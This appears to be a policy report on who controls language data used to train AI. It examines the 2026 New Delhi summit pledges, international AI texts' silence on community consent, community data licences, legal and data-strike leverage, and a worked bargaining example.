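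Bhatia and colleagues, who work for civil-society and academic organisations, call the pledge "a massive step forward". Campaigners can at least quote this public promise back to the companies. Bhatia and colleagues also want independent testers, regular publication of detailed results, and reports to the communities that helped.

#### What it leaves out

Even with those additions, the pledge would cover only how well the finished product works. Neither the Asia Group's summary nor Nolan's in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) mentions asking speakers for consent, letting them own the data, paying them or disclosing where the data came from. Meta could test a speech model in Suba and report the score without saying whose recordings it had used. The pledge might also increase demand for language data, since developers often respond to a poor score by adding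 training data.

It also required little of the largest companies. In November 2025, three months before the summit, OpenAI published IndQA, a test of 2,278 questions in 12 languages used in India, including Telugu. India is the second-largest market for both OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have good commercial reasons to test their models there anyway.

#### What has happened since

The Asia Group expects signatories to report their progress through existing channels, such as the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The next summit is in 2027, so they still have time.

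In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cited the pledge in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*. The paper discusses how to test whether people can get a model's help with weapons or cyberattacks by writing in languages other than English. According to the paper, most multilingual safety tests cover only 10 to 20 languages. The work is useful, but it treats small languages mainly as a security gap. Suba speakers can't learn from it whether any company's model has improved in their language.

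#### The investment announced at the same summit

The companies' spending plans were much more specific than their pledges. The table gives the main ones, from Nolan and the Asia Group.

| Company | On a list of signatories? | Spending or business announced |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | No | $110 billion over seven years for data centres and AI |
| Adani Group | No | $100 billion for data centres by 2035 |
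| Microsoft | Yes | $50 billion across developing countries by 2030, which it had already committed |
| Google | Yes | A $15 billion AI hub it had already announced, and two new $30 million programmes |
| OpenAI | Yes | 100 megawatts of capacity in an Indian company's data centre |
| Anthropic | Yes | Its first Indian office, and tests developed with three Indian organisations |

Vaishnaw said that India expected more than $200 billion of investment within two years. EnterpriseAM reports a higher total, $250 billion for infrastructure and $20 billion for advanced technology. These figures don't fit the schedules in the table. If Reliance and Adani spread their spending evenly, they would contribute only about $50 billion in the first two years. Both companies are Indian, so American firms had less financial leverage over the host than the headline total suggests.

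India had strong reason to propose pledges that all the companies could sign, and better testing is much easier to agree on than payment for data, but there is no evidence that India weakened the pledges to attract money. Some policymakers told Nolan that the summit felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes a gradual shift in the summits' agenda since 2023, from the risks of advanced AI to its spread and adoption.

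### When pledges take the place of rules

Companies now often respond to demands for regulation with pledges. In September 2026, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI were among the signatories of a White House accord on "Super Intelligence". Under the accord, companies set up their own safety controls and submit them to internal and independent external reviews, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks* (2026). In December, several developers accepted the ten Dumfries House Principles on responsible AI, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*.

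The best argument for pledges is that they can precede rules and make those rules easier to write. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about the risks of AI, told Nolan that the New Delhi commitments might begin a process leading to binding international agreements. The White House is considering giving its accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

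A law based on a pledge starts from what companies were willing to sign. If governments turned the New Delhi pledge into law word for word, companies would have to test their models in more languages but could still take data without asking permission.

### Who pays for datasets and meetings

Many language projects depend on company money, and the funder can set conditions. In 2026 Microsoft, Google.org, the Gates Foundation and the Masakhane African Languages Hub offered grants of up to $250,000 for projects in African languages, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane African Languages Hub, Microsoft, Gates Foundation and Google.org Launch Open Call* (2026). For another round of grants, Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call* required applicants to commit to "fully open-licensed datasets".

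An open licence lets a start-up in Nairobi use the data as freely as Microsoft can. But a group that wanted to keep control of its recordings, as Te Hiku Media does, would not have been eligible.

Companies also help pay for research and discussion. Microsoft and the Geneva Graduate Institute lead an initiative that includes work on speech recognition in Ghana. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, is a partner and gave the initiative a session at one of its events (ITU, *AI for the Global Majority Initiative*).

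#### A lunch in New York

On 22 September 2026, during the opening weeks of the UN General Assembly, UNESCO, Microsoft and The GovLab, a research centre at New York University, held a 90-minute working lunch on Indigenous-led AI. They invited about 15 to 20 people to the event in Manhattan. The GovLab (2026) announced it as a discussion of data commons, which are shared collections whose contributors set the conditions for access and use. The organisers planned to ask what partnerships and skills Indigenous teams needed, and how to fund more of these teams without taking away their control.

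According to AIthropology Lab's *Whose Knowledge?* (2026), the conclusions UNESCO published in October call for Indigenous peoples to make decisions from the earliest stages of a system's design. The conclusions go well beyond the New Delhi pledge, but they are not binding on Microsoft or anyone else.

#### The New Commons Incubator

The same three organisations run the New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures, a six-month programme of training and mentoring. Indigenous experts choose five or six teams, which work out how to govern a data commons and present their proposals to possible funders. The programme doesn't create any data commons itself, according to The GovLab's *New Commons Incubator Launches to Support Indigenous-Led Language and Cultural Data Commons*.

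It attracted 180 applications from more than 50 countries, so only about one in thirty could get a place. The rules also favour people already backed by an organisation, because every application needs a letter of support from an institution. Telugu speakers can't benefit unless they work with an Indigenous community.

Microsoft's involvement has advantages. The company can provide money and engineers while UNESCO is losing its American funding, and it can put a language into software that people already use. The organisers have also limited what the partners can take by promising, on the application form, *New Commons Incubator for Indigenous Languages and Cultures*, not to collect, store or use data about Indigenous communities, and to delete the application materials within two months of choosing the teams.

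The main objection is that a likely buyer of language data is helping to set the terms on which communities offer it. AIthropology Lab raises this concern about Microsoft's involvement. The promise on the form doesn't fully resolve it, because the organisers also chose the subject of the meeting. They announced questions about what Indigenous teams need, but none about what Microsoft had already trained on or whether it would stop if a community asked.

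The teams have a similar problem finding funding. A team designing a commons with strict access limits would need a funder that accepts those limits, and Microsoft's LINGUA grants would have excluded such a project. The incubator is still worth having, since a community with a clear governance plan is better prepared to refuse a bad offer. The incubator would be more independent if some of its funding came from organisations that don't build AI models.

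### Where companies disagree

Companies don't always want the same rules, and regulators can use their disagreements. Once several large developers have accepted a rule, others can hardly call it impossible to follow. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the safety chapter, so it avoided the copyright chapter, in which companies promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt.

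Open-weight and closed developers also compete over what governments should buy. At the New Delhi summit, Arthur Mensch, head of Mistral, which releases many of its models as open weights, argued that public institutions need control of the "turn-on and turn-off button" for their AI. A hospital has that control if it runs a model on its own computers, but not if it pays for access to a closed model. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, told Nolan that countries and communities at the summit wanted AI that was open-source and "culturally tailored".

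Michael Kratsios, who leads science and technology policy at the White House, told the same summit that countries should build their own AI capabilities on top of American technology, an approach that suits American suppliers. Sarvam, which launched models in 22 Indian languages at the summit, would rather sell Indian customers an Indian model. A language community may get better service when these companies compete for its speakers.

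They have much more in common on data. Nasscom, which represents Indian technology companies as well as Google and Microsoft, sat on the Indian government committee that proposed royalties for copyright holders in December 2025, and it formally dissented. Local companies have a particular reason to worry about such rules, because if India required consent only for new data, Sarvam would have to ask for recordings it still needed, while OpenAI could keep using what it had already copied.

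## Do the agreed texts mention the taking of language data?

Among the main international texts on AI, only UNESCO's roadmap on multilingualism would give language communities a say in how others collect and use their language data, and it is not binding. Most of the other texts mention language, but mainly as something AI systems don't cover well enough. The New Delhi Declaration, which 90 governments endorsed in February 2026, does not mention language.

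### What the texts contain

The table grades nine texts. Governments agreed on most of them, but experts wrote the Scientific Panel's report and two ambassadors wrote the summary of the Global Dialogue.

| Text | Language | Taking of data | Consent or benefit | Enforceable right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Yes, as something AI could preserve or endanger | No | Consent of individuals, where the law requires it | No |
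| Global Digital Compact (2024) | As a gap: more services in more languages | Only in general terms | Yes, for data in general | No |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | No | No | Protection of personal data only | Only for personal data, in states that ratify |
| Paris summit statement (2025) | One reference to "linguistic diversity" | No | No | No |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | No | No | No | No |
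| Scientific Panel's preliminary report, executive summary (2026) | As a gap | No | No | No |
| Group of 77 statement to the Global Dialogue (2026) | No | No | No | No |
| Global Dialogue co-chairs' areas of convergence (2026) | As one of AI's "implications" | No | No | No |
| UNESCO multilingualism roadmap (2025 draft) | Yes | Yes | Yes: communities would decide | No |

The strongest wording that UN members as a whole have accepted is in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote. Governments committed to letting "individuals and groups" give and withdraw consent to the use of their data. The word "groups" is unusual, since privacy law normally protects individuals, and Māori speakers could fairly quote it to OpenAI. But the compact doesn't define a group or specify who can speak for one. It mentions language in a different passage, on offering digital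 services and teaching materials in more languages. Paragraph 48, reproduced in ITU's *Interoperable data governance*, leaves the sharing of benefits to the UN working group on data governance.

UNESCO's recommendation also addresses language and consent separately. It encourages member states to use AI to preserve endangered languages, and to study whether translation software and voice assistants might hasten the loss of others. Its chapter on data favours training datasets with a valid legal basis, including the consent of the people the data describes where the law requires it. The law seldom requires the consent of a language community, so this provision generally leaves such communities out.

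The Council of Europe convention is the only treaty in the table. It sets no standard for how well AI must work in different languages, as Olofsson (2026) points out in *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded*. It doesn't mention collecting language data either. Its duty to protect privacy and personal data may help an identifiable speaker on a recording, but not the language community.

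Olofsson, who works at the UN but writes in a personal capacity, argues that most policies treat language as a problem of coverage when the real issue is control. The executive summary of the UN's Scientific Panel fits that description. The panel warns of "cultural and linguistic erasure" and reports that data on different languages is concentrated in the places where companies build AI. The obvious remedy for such a shortage is more data. The co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue likewise lists data, alongside computing power and skills, as something countries have too little of, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

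The Group of 77 (2026) went further, telling the Global Dialogue that data is a "strategic resource" and asking for "fair access to data". Its statement doesn't mention language, consent or Indigenous peoples. In September the group's foreign ministers complained in their *Ministerial Declaration* (Group of 77, 2026) that unfair structures in trade, finance and technology persist. This complaint concerns inequality between countries, and a government could remedy it by acquiring more data itself.

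UNESCO's roadmap is the exception, since its consultation draft would let language communities decide how linguistic data is governed. Olofsson describes the 2026 roadmap as calling for "community participation" in governing this data. Participation can mean much less than deciding, although the phrase may just be shorthand for the same thing.

### The New Delhi Declaration and its draft

The declaration's full text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), does not contain the words "language", "data", "consent" or "Indigenous". It refers to "AI resources" rather than data, and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The topics it covers include skills, energy use, science and economic growth.

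On 10 February, nine days before the date on the declaration, EU officials sent national delegations in Brussels a draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). It already lacks all four words. Apart from the list of endorsers, which had still to be filled in, the final version differs only in spelling and grammar, such as "complimentarily" becoming "complementarity" and "work to fostering" becoming "work to foster". So nobody removed a passage on language in the last nine days.

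Somebody may have done so earlier. The cover note calls the draft "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but none seems to be public. The 2025 Paris summit gives some reason to wonder about it. India co-chaired that summit, and its statement did refer to linguistic diversity. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, but a year later both endorsed the statement from New Delhi.

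Neither the United States nor Britain had given language as a reason for refusing to sign in Paris, so their refusals don't show that India dropped language to win them over. The Americans objected to excessive regulation, and the British wanted more on national security and more practical detail. The New Delhi text also omits nearly everything else that 90 governments might argue about, including human rights, privacy and copyright, so the omission of language data is weak evidence that anyone was worried about it in particular.

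### What people said aloud

Politicians have been much blunter in speeches. In September 2026 Philip Davis, prime minister of the Bahamas, told the General Assembly: "This is colonisation by data. It does not arrive with ships and flags." According to IANS's *UN hears warning of 'colonisation by data'* (2026), Davis called data the newest raw material of the world economy and argued that digital platforms could take information from developing societies and give them back versions of their own identities that were shaped elsewhere. Tonga warned the same meeting that Pacific data and traditional knowledge must not feed new technology while island communities get little back.

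These speeches nearly make the charge about language data. Davis spoke about data and identity in general, and the official language of the Bahamas is English. Tonga wanted control over *national* data, which a government could exercise without consulting a language's speakers. Jahangir and Hendrix (2026), in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, found that other governments that week mostly asked for a larger part in making the rules and better access to AI.

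The Global Dialogue had come closer to the subject in July, in a three-hour session on the social, cultural and linguistic effects of AI. The United Nations' automatic transcript, *AI opportunities and implications*, is not an official record. Guilherme Patriota, the Brazilian ambassador who chairs the working group on data governance, said, "AI gobbles up data, but data belongs to people." He added that people had not necessarily consented to the use of their data, and asked for a fair share of the benefits for those who produced it.

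The Philippine delegate wanted consent, attribution and fair pay in the creative sector, and objected to treating traditional knowledge as raw material. Costa Rica's ambassador quoted a warning from a regional meeting that Latin America must not become merely "a market, a source of data, or a testing ground". Russia's deputy foreign minister spoke of "digital neocolonialism" and, in the same speech, called for non-discriminatory access to data.

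But most speakers who brought up language wanted AI companies to take more interest in their own languages. Estonia's president, Alar Karis, worried that young people would switch to English if AI handled Estonian badly. He reported with approval that a leading newspaper had given an Estonian institution all its articles since the 19th century, so that models could learn the modern language. Sri Lanka's envoy feared that the market would leave hundreds of languages behind. Slovenia and Guatemala made similar appeals.

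In the session, only Patriota and the Philippine delegate raised consent to the use of people's data or creative work. Neither applied it to language communities, and nobody asked that companies get a community's permission before training AI on its language.

Campaigners asked for more. Before the meeting, two coalitions declared that AI had "consolidated the neocolonial structures of development", as quoted in CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance*. Afterwards five coalitions wrote a joint assessment, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), with requests for the co-chairs' summary, which had not yet appeared. They wanted:

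- safeguards for collective privacy, and a right for communities to steward the use and reuse of their data;
- data about poorly documented populations that has a known origin and rests on consent;
- transparency rules that reach the collections of text on which companies train their models.

The coalitions also condemned "data extraction without consent" and datasets that repeat "old colonial patterns", but in a passage about harm to women and gender-diverse people. When they mentioned "underrepresented linguistic communities", they asked for datasets that reflect those communities better. A right for communities to steward their data would presumably include language communities, but even the coalitions did not explicitly connect the two demands.

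### When does an omission amount to silencing?

Political scientists have argued about this since the 1960s. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticized their colleagues for measuring power by who won open disputes. They argued that a powerful party can also prevent a dispute from opening by ensuring that public bodies consider only matters harmless to it. They later called the result a "nondecision". A landlord seeks a nondecision, for example, by inviting a tenant to discuss the rent but not the damp.

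The best-known example comes from Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed rules against air pollution in 1949, while Gary, which was just as dirty, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed much of the delay to U.S. Steel, which dominated Gary. The company hardly needed to lobby, because local politicians expected it to object and avoided the subject. East Chicago had several companies, none of which had as much influence over the town.

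Steven Lukes added in *Power: A Radical View* (1974) that people may not complain at all, because the powerful have influenced what they know and want, so the existing arrangement seems natural to them. Speakers of a language, for example, might never object to the scraping of their websites because they assume that anything online is free to use.

The political scientist Nelson Polsby saw a problem with all such arguments. Countless subjects never reach an agenda, and a researcher who dislikes the outcome can blame power for any of them. The missing words in New Delhi therefore prove nothing by themselves. Evidence of silencing would have to look more like this:

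- an early draft with wording on language data, a later draft without it, and some record of who objected;
- a request that organisers turned down while they accepted similar requests from others;
- two comparable negotiations, one with a powerful party present and one without, where the subject comes up only in its absence;
- for Lukes's version, speakers who accept the taking of their language data until they learn how companies use it, and then object.

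A passage may also be missing for more innocent reasons: nobody proposed it, states disagreed about it, or they left the subject to another forum. Open disagreement is not silencing, even if the stronger side wins, but the two are harder to tell apart when an objector works behind closed doors and the published text shows no sign of a dispute.

### Did nobody propose the wording?

This is the most likely explanation for UNESCO's recommendation. Governments adopted it in November 2021, ten months before OpenAI released Whisper and a year before ChatGPT. Indigenous researchers had already published the CARE principles, so the idea of collective control over data was available. But few diplomats would have connected that idea with chatbots.

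Drafters of later texts can plead ignorance much less plausibly. South Centre's *G20 Task Force* (2025), a statement to a G20 meeting in September 2025, affirms that states may make rules on "fair remuneration for data contributions". Any government drafting a text on AI after that could have used this wording.

It may still explain the Group of 77's statement, since a common position has to suit every member. Two members, the Philippines and Costa Rica, went further in their own speeches than the group did in its joint one. The members negotiate in private, so outsiders can't tell whether the two countries asked for stronger wording.

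### Did states disagree?

Governments did disagree about related matters. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compares governments' statements to the Global Dialogue. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to be based on human rights law, while the statements of the Group of 77, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The scholars conclude that access to AI is the only recurring theme on which governments might make commitments.

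Disagreement of this kind probably explains much of the New Delhi Declaration. Its endorsers include the United States, China, Russia, Iran and Israel, and a host who wants all of them to endorse a text will avoid contentious subjects. Disagreement explains less well why the word "language" is missing, since it was in the Paris text and few governments could object to it. India may have thought that the companies' pledge on testing, announced the same day, dealt with the subject. The earlier draft and governments' comments on it would settle the question.

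Disagreement alone does not seem to explain why a subject was left out of the co-chairs' summary. Governments were split over human rights, yet the co-chairs listed the protection of human rights as an area of "emerging convergence".

### Did they leave it to another forum?

The Global Digital Compact is the clearest case here because governments named the forum. At the Global Dialogue, Patriota expected the working group to finish its report by the end of 2026 and send it to its parent commission the following April, and then to the General Assembly.

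The Scientific Panel has a similar reason for its restraint. It may not prescribe policy, so it could report that companies take language data without asking, but it could not call for a right to refuse. The panel does have relevant expertise, since two of its members, Vukosi Marivate of South Africa and Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Uganda, have built datasets for African languages.

The Council of Europe's negotiators could also point to older treaties on personal data and copyright, though neither kind covers a language community. Outsiders cannot tell whether any government raised the taking of language data, because the negotiators had moved the drafting into a closed group. The Paris statement lists linguistic diversity next to intellectual property among subjects for "global reflection", and the published text does not show whether anyone had wanted to include more.

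The forums have begun to refer the subject of language data to one another. The compact sends it to the working group, and the civil-society coalitions want the Global Dialogue to follow the working group's lead. Yet Patriota, the working group's chair, said when the moderator asked what the Dialogue should do that the UN should use it to reach a common understanding on consent and benefits. Leaving a subject to another forum is reasonable if that forum can deal with it, but the Dialogue can't decide anything. While this continues, a company that would rather not discuss language data can easily avoid doing so.

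### The case closest to silencing

The co-chairs' summary of the Global Dialogue is the only text for which the public record shows that a request was made and left out. Patriota and the Philippine delegate raised consent during the session. The session's co-chairs then summed up. They were Marc-Alexandre Doumba, Gabon's digital minister, and Rashid Khan, co-founder of Yellow.ai, a company that sells AI systems for customer service.

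Khan's summary stressed skills, public infrastructure and local models in local languages, built "on data that belongs to users", but did not mention consent or payment. Doumba said that Khan's priorities would "anchor our co-chair summary" and hoped that communities would see their knowledge "reflected, not erased". The five coalitions submitted their requests at the end of July, but the four areas of convergence in the final summary include none of their requests on the taking of language data.

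Children's rights did much better. Kitty van der Heijden of UNICEF, the UN's agency for children, told the same session that children's data "belong to children" and are not raw material. Te Hiku Media argues almost exactly the same about Māori speech. The co-chairs' summary later singled out the protection of children, though as protection from harm rather than ownership of data.

This looks like a mild nondecision. Children had a UN agency to speak for them and the backing of the secretary-general, who had talked at length about their safety that morning. Hardly any government opposes protecting them. Only two speakers in three hours raised consent to the use of data, and a co-chair looking for common ground could have left it out in good faith. The list of themes, which governments had settled by consensus in 2025, also steered discussion towards the "linguistic implications" of AI and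 away from where the data came from.

The United States, the government most likely to object to benefit-sharing, was absent or nearly absent from the Global Dialogue, but the summary still left the subject out. American pressure in the room therefore can't explain the omission. The co-chairs may have avoided the subject because they wanted the United States to come to the next meeting, much as Gary's politicians avoided upsetting U.S. Steel in Crenson's account, but the resemblance is the only evidence for this.

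Lukes's version is the hardest to test. On that view, President Karis might be glad to see a newspaper's archive go into AI training because he has absorbed the companies' way of seeing things. But Karis knows the subject well, acknowledged the copyright problems and has a good reason to want the technology, because Estonian may decline without it. It would be condescending to treat his position as a failure to understand Estonia's interests. Suba speakers may feel as he does, or as Te Hiku Media does. To find out, someone would have to explain to them how a speech model uses Bible recordings, and then ask.

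## What leverage do language communities have?

Suppose Suba speakers were told how a speech model uses Bible recordings, and most of them objected. Without a seat at the UN, they could still refuse to make new recordings, attach conditions to any they control, build their own model, sue, complain in public, or back a government that shares their aims. How much this affects a company depends mostly on whether the company can get what it wants another way.

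### Refusing to record

Refusing to take part is the simplest step a language community can take and the easiest to get around, because a project like Omnilingual ASR needs only ten willing speakers. A refusal works only if nearly every speaker joins it or the community has an institution whose decisions its members accept.

The Lakota Language Consortium, a nonprofit, had recorded elders for years and claimed copyright in the teaching materials it made from their speech. In May 2022 the tribal council of the Standing Rock Sioux, whose reservation lies in North and South Dakota, voted to banish the organisation. The banishment could stop further recording on the reservation, but it did not give the tribe copyright in the existing materials.

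A community can also decide whether to take part before anyone has built anything. AIthropology Lab's *A language is not an event* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting in southern Mexico where fifteen digital activists who speak Tsotsil, Tseltal and Ch'ol discussed whether and how to engage with AI. Marco Martínez, an activist who speaks Ayuujk, another Mexican language, sees little point in adding a language to a system whose code belongs to someone else.

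### Licences with conditions

A community can share some of its data under a licence. Most of the African datasets described earlier use CC BY 4.0, which requires only credit. Three newer licences are more selective.

| Licence | Who may use the data or tools free | Who must pay or give something | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaitiakitanga | Nobody automatically; Te Hiku Media decides whether a use fits Māori customs | No fixed price | Te Hiku Media's own tools and data |
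| Nwulite Obodo (NOODL) | Users in countries that the World Bank does not class as high-income | Users in high-income countries, before they start | One Dholuo speech dataset, as of April 2026 |
| Esethu | Researchers and other non-commercial users anywhere, and African companies | Companies from outside Africa | One isiXhosa speech dataset |

#### Kaitiakitanga

Te Hiku Media, the Māori station that objected to Whisper, has written a version of its *kaitiakitanga* licence for each of its tools. *Kaitiakitanga* is a Māori word close to "guardianship". The *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers the service that lets other software use the station's language models. It offers access only to people whose intentions fit Māori customs and values. They must also sign a binding agreement not to use the service for surveillance, tracking, mining Māori data or building collections of Māori text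 or speech, according to *How Indigenous communities in New Zealand are protecting their data* (Kukutai, 2024).

The ban on building collections protects Te Hiku Media from a competitor that would use its transcripts to train a rival model. The station's *Kaituhi Kaitiakitanga License*, which covers its transcription tool, has a similar ban. It also forbids others from reusing the licence itself without approval, although the station hopes to set an international example.

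The version that matters most for individual speakers covers Rongo, a pronunciation app. Recordings stay on the user's phone unless the user chooses to share them. Te Hiku Media then becomes the guardian of the shared recordings and may use them to improve its models, but only for purposes that fit its values and support the Māori language. Users don't vote on each use, so the arrangement depends on their trust in Te Hiku Media.

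#### Nwulite Obodo

The legal scholars Chijioke Okorie and Melissa Omino wrote the Nwulite Obodo licence. Users in developing countries pay nothing, but they must release adapted versions on the same terms and keep them within developing countries, according to *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* by CIPIT, a Kenyan law centre that helped create the licence. Everyone else must provide a royalty or another benefit before using the data. A user who breaks the terms loses the licence but can get it back by correcting the violation within 30 days.

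The data provider chooses the benefit, which could be money, access to computers, training or a role in development. *An experiment in equitable data licensing* (Tarkowski, 2026) describes how this worked for DhoNam, a speech dataset in Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset attended workshops to discuss how to share it, and they chose the licence themselves. CIPIT also mentions limits on commercial use, but Tarkowski finds no such general limit in the legal text.

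The World Bank's list of high-income countries is a poor guide to who has power in AI. As of April 2026, Alibaba could use the Dholuo recordings free because China was not classified as high-income, while Te Hiku Media would have had to offer a benefit because New Zealand was. If the World Bank reclassified China as high-income, Chinese users would have five years to meet the same requirement.

#### Esethu

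Under the Esethu licence, the South African company Lelapa AI charges a fee to companies from outside Africa, including those from India or Brazil. *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) counts a company as African if it is registered and headquartered on the continent, or if Africans are its largest shareholders. All proceeds must go into new language data, so speakers benefit through paid recording work rather than a share they could spend on something else, such as a school.

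The first dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa, a South African language, read by eight paid speakers. Training on it cut the word error rate of one of Meta's models from 35.6% to 31%. The test used 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the true improvement could be quite different.

Rajab and colleagues also project that licence fees could expand the ten hours to 893 within a year, which looks far too optimistic. They assume that monthly revenue starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and grows by 20% a quarter. Over twelve months this adds up to about 16% of that cost, which would pay for less than two more hours unless recording became much cheaper.

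#### Can anyone enforce them?

No breach of the three licences seems to be publicly known, and no court seems to have ruled on one. This is only weak evidence that companies obey them, because outsiders can rarely tell what a company trained on. Tarkowski treats enforcement of the Nwulite Obodo licence as an open question.

A licence also binds only people who need permission. In June 2025 two American judges held that training AI on books was fair use in the cases before them. If courts took the same view of speech recordings, a company that found a copy of the Dholuo dataset might not need the licence. Te Hiku Media is better protected because it controls access to its service and first asks users to sign a contract, which binds them even where copyright would allow the use.

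Funders are another obstacle. According to Okorie, whom Tarkowski cites, they typically require African projects to release data under CC0, which gives up nearly all control over it. Okorie also found at workshops that many people working on language technology used open licences without fully understanding them. A community may therefore have to turn down a grant to keep conditions on how its data is used, and it may not realise in time that it has this choice.

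### Building a model, going to court and finding allies

A community that builds its own model gets a tool without a large company's help. It can also negotiate with companies from a stronger position, because it still has a working tool if talks fail. Te Hiku Media and the University of Waikato have built such models for Māori. The isiXhosa team built its model with ten hours of speech, but it started from Meta's model, and someone has to maintain the result after the grant ends.

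Courts have given language communities less leverage. In 2006 leaders of the Mapuche, an Indigenous people in Chile and Argentina, went to court in Chile because Microsoft had produced a version of Windows in their language without their permission. They argued that the language was part of their collective heritage. The case does not seem to have produced a ruling in their favour.

The Havasupai, who live in the Grand Canyon, had more success with a claim about reuse. Members of the tribe had given blood to researchers at Arizona State University for work on diabetes, and later learned that researchers had also used it to study schizophrenia and the tribe's origins. In 2010 the university paid 41 members $700,000 and returned the samples. The case closely resembles that of the Bible recordings, where people also agreed to one use and got another. Unlike the university, which could return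 the samples, Meta can't remove a reader's voice from a model that other people have downloaded.

Kukutai points out that even New Zealand has no law on Māori data sovereignty, and that its Privacy Act does not recognise collective privacy. She concludes that the best defence against misuse may be Māori communities themselves.

Publicity costs less than a lawsuit, but it works best against companies that need local goodwill. OpenAI could ignore the criticism of Whisper because probably few of its customers chose its products for how well they handle Māori. Google is more vulnerable to bad publicity in Africa because the universities that collect speech for it there could decline to join its next project.

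A community can also offer a government its political support. Māori make up about 17% of New Zealand's population, and their tribes have considerable political and economic influence, partly through settlements of historical claims. In 2021 the Waitangi Tribunal, which hears Māori claims against the state, found that digital trade rules in a Pacific trade agreement posed significant risks to Māori and that the government had not done enough to protect them. Most of the tribunal's findings are not binding, but a government that wants Māori votes has reason to pay attention to them, whereas Kenya's politicians have far fewer votes to gain from Suba speakers.

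### What happens when people withhold data

If enough people stop supplying data to a company, its products should get worse. Vincent, Hecht and Sen (2019), in *Data Strikes*, tested this idea on a film recommendation system. They took a million ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people, deleted the simulated strikers' ratings and retrained the system on the rest. They measured what share of the films each person liked appeared at the top of that person's recommendations. Strikers kept using the system, but it could only rank films for them by average rating.

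With all the data, the system placed 77.4% of the liked films at the top. A strike by a random 30% of users lowered this to 76.7%, erasing half of the 1.4 percentage points that personalisation had added. When the strikers also stopped using the system, the figure fell to 53.9%, mainly because the company lost them as customers.

Strikes did less damage to a system with more data. In a dataset twenty times as large, a 30% strike removed 37% of the benefit of personalisation, and most of that loss fell on the strikers. Other users lost 4%, compared with 25% in the smaller dataset.

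These results probably don't carry over to small languages, for several reasons:

- **Size.** Thirty per cent of a large company's users would be a mass movement. All Suba speakers together would be far less than 1%.
- **Who suffers.** In the simulation, a strike by half of the users under 18 hurt other users under 18 about nine times as much as it hurt everyone else. Similarly, if Suba speakers withheld their speech, a chatbot would get worse at Suba and stay just as good at English, which brings in far more money.
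- **Old copies.** The simulated company deleted the strikers' data and retrained. A real company can keep using a model it has already trained. *Data Leverage* (2020), a framework that Vincent helped to write, therefore makes the effect of strikes depend on laws that force companies to delete or retrain models.

Website owners who refuse crawling also seem to have little effect on models' overall performance. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) found that models trained only on pages whose owners allow crawling still performed well. But the models were small enough for a university to train, and the result could change if many more owners refused.

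#### Giving data to a rival

People can also use their data to help a company's competitor. Vincent and Hecht (2021), in *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage” Against Technology Companies?*, simulated a large company with a full dataset and a small one with almost none. Between 1% and 50% of users gave their data to the small company. They ran this on four tasks: predicting film ratings, recommending content on Pinterest, classifying pictures and detecting abusive comments. For pictures and comments, they sampled items instead of users because the data did not identify who had supplied each item.

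The first contributions helped most. With data from 5% of users, the small company closed at least half the gap between a crude baseline and the large company's performance, and with data from 10% to 20%, it closed at least 80%. Deleting the same data from the large company added little, narrowing the gap by at most another five percentage points at 30% participation.

This tactic may suit small languages much better than a strike. A community can't cut off OpenAI's supply of text, but it may hold most of the good recordings in its own language, and the first hundred hours matter a great deal to a company that has none. Te Hiku Media could probably make a company of its choice the best at Māori speech. But there may be no rival that wants data in Suba. Vincent and Hecht did not test the tactic on large language models, because models like GPT-3 were too expensive to retrain repeatedly.

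### A bargaining example

Suppose a company and a language community try to agree on a price for the community's data. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that people who produce information need to bargain together. Copying information costs almost nothing, so competition between sellers drives its price towards zero.

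The following negotiation and its numbers are invented. A company wants to license a language community's recordings, which are worth V to the company. Without a deal, the company gets F from alternatives such as scraped audio, and the community gets C, perhaps from another buyer or from the value of keeping the recordings private. F and C are the two sides' outside options.

If the company pays P, it gains V − P − F compared with no deal, and the community gains P − C. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash set out conditions that a fair settlement should meet, and showed that only one settlement meets them all: the one that makes the product of the two gains as large as possible. Here that means equal gains:

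V − P − F = P − C

P = (V − F + C) / 2

A deal is possible only if V is greater than F + C. Otherwise no payment can leave both sides better off.

| Situation | V | F | C | Payment | Gain for each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company can scrape | 100 | 80 | 5 | 12.5 | 7.5 |
| The law bars scraping | 100 | 0 | 5 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| The company can scrape, but the community finds another buyer | 100 | 80 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
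| A small language, with scraping barred | 4 | 0 | 5 | No deal | None |

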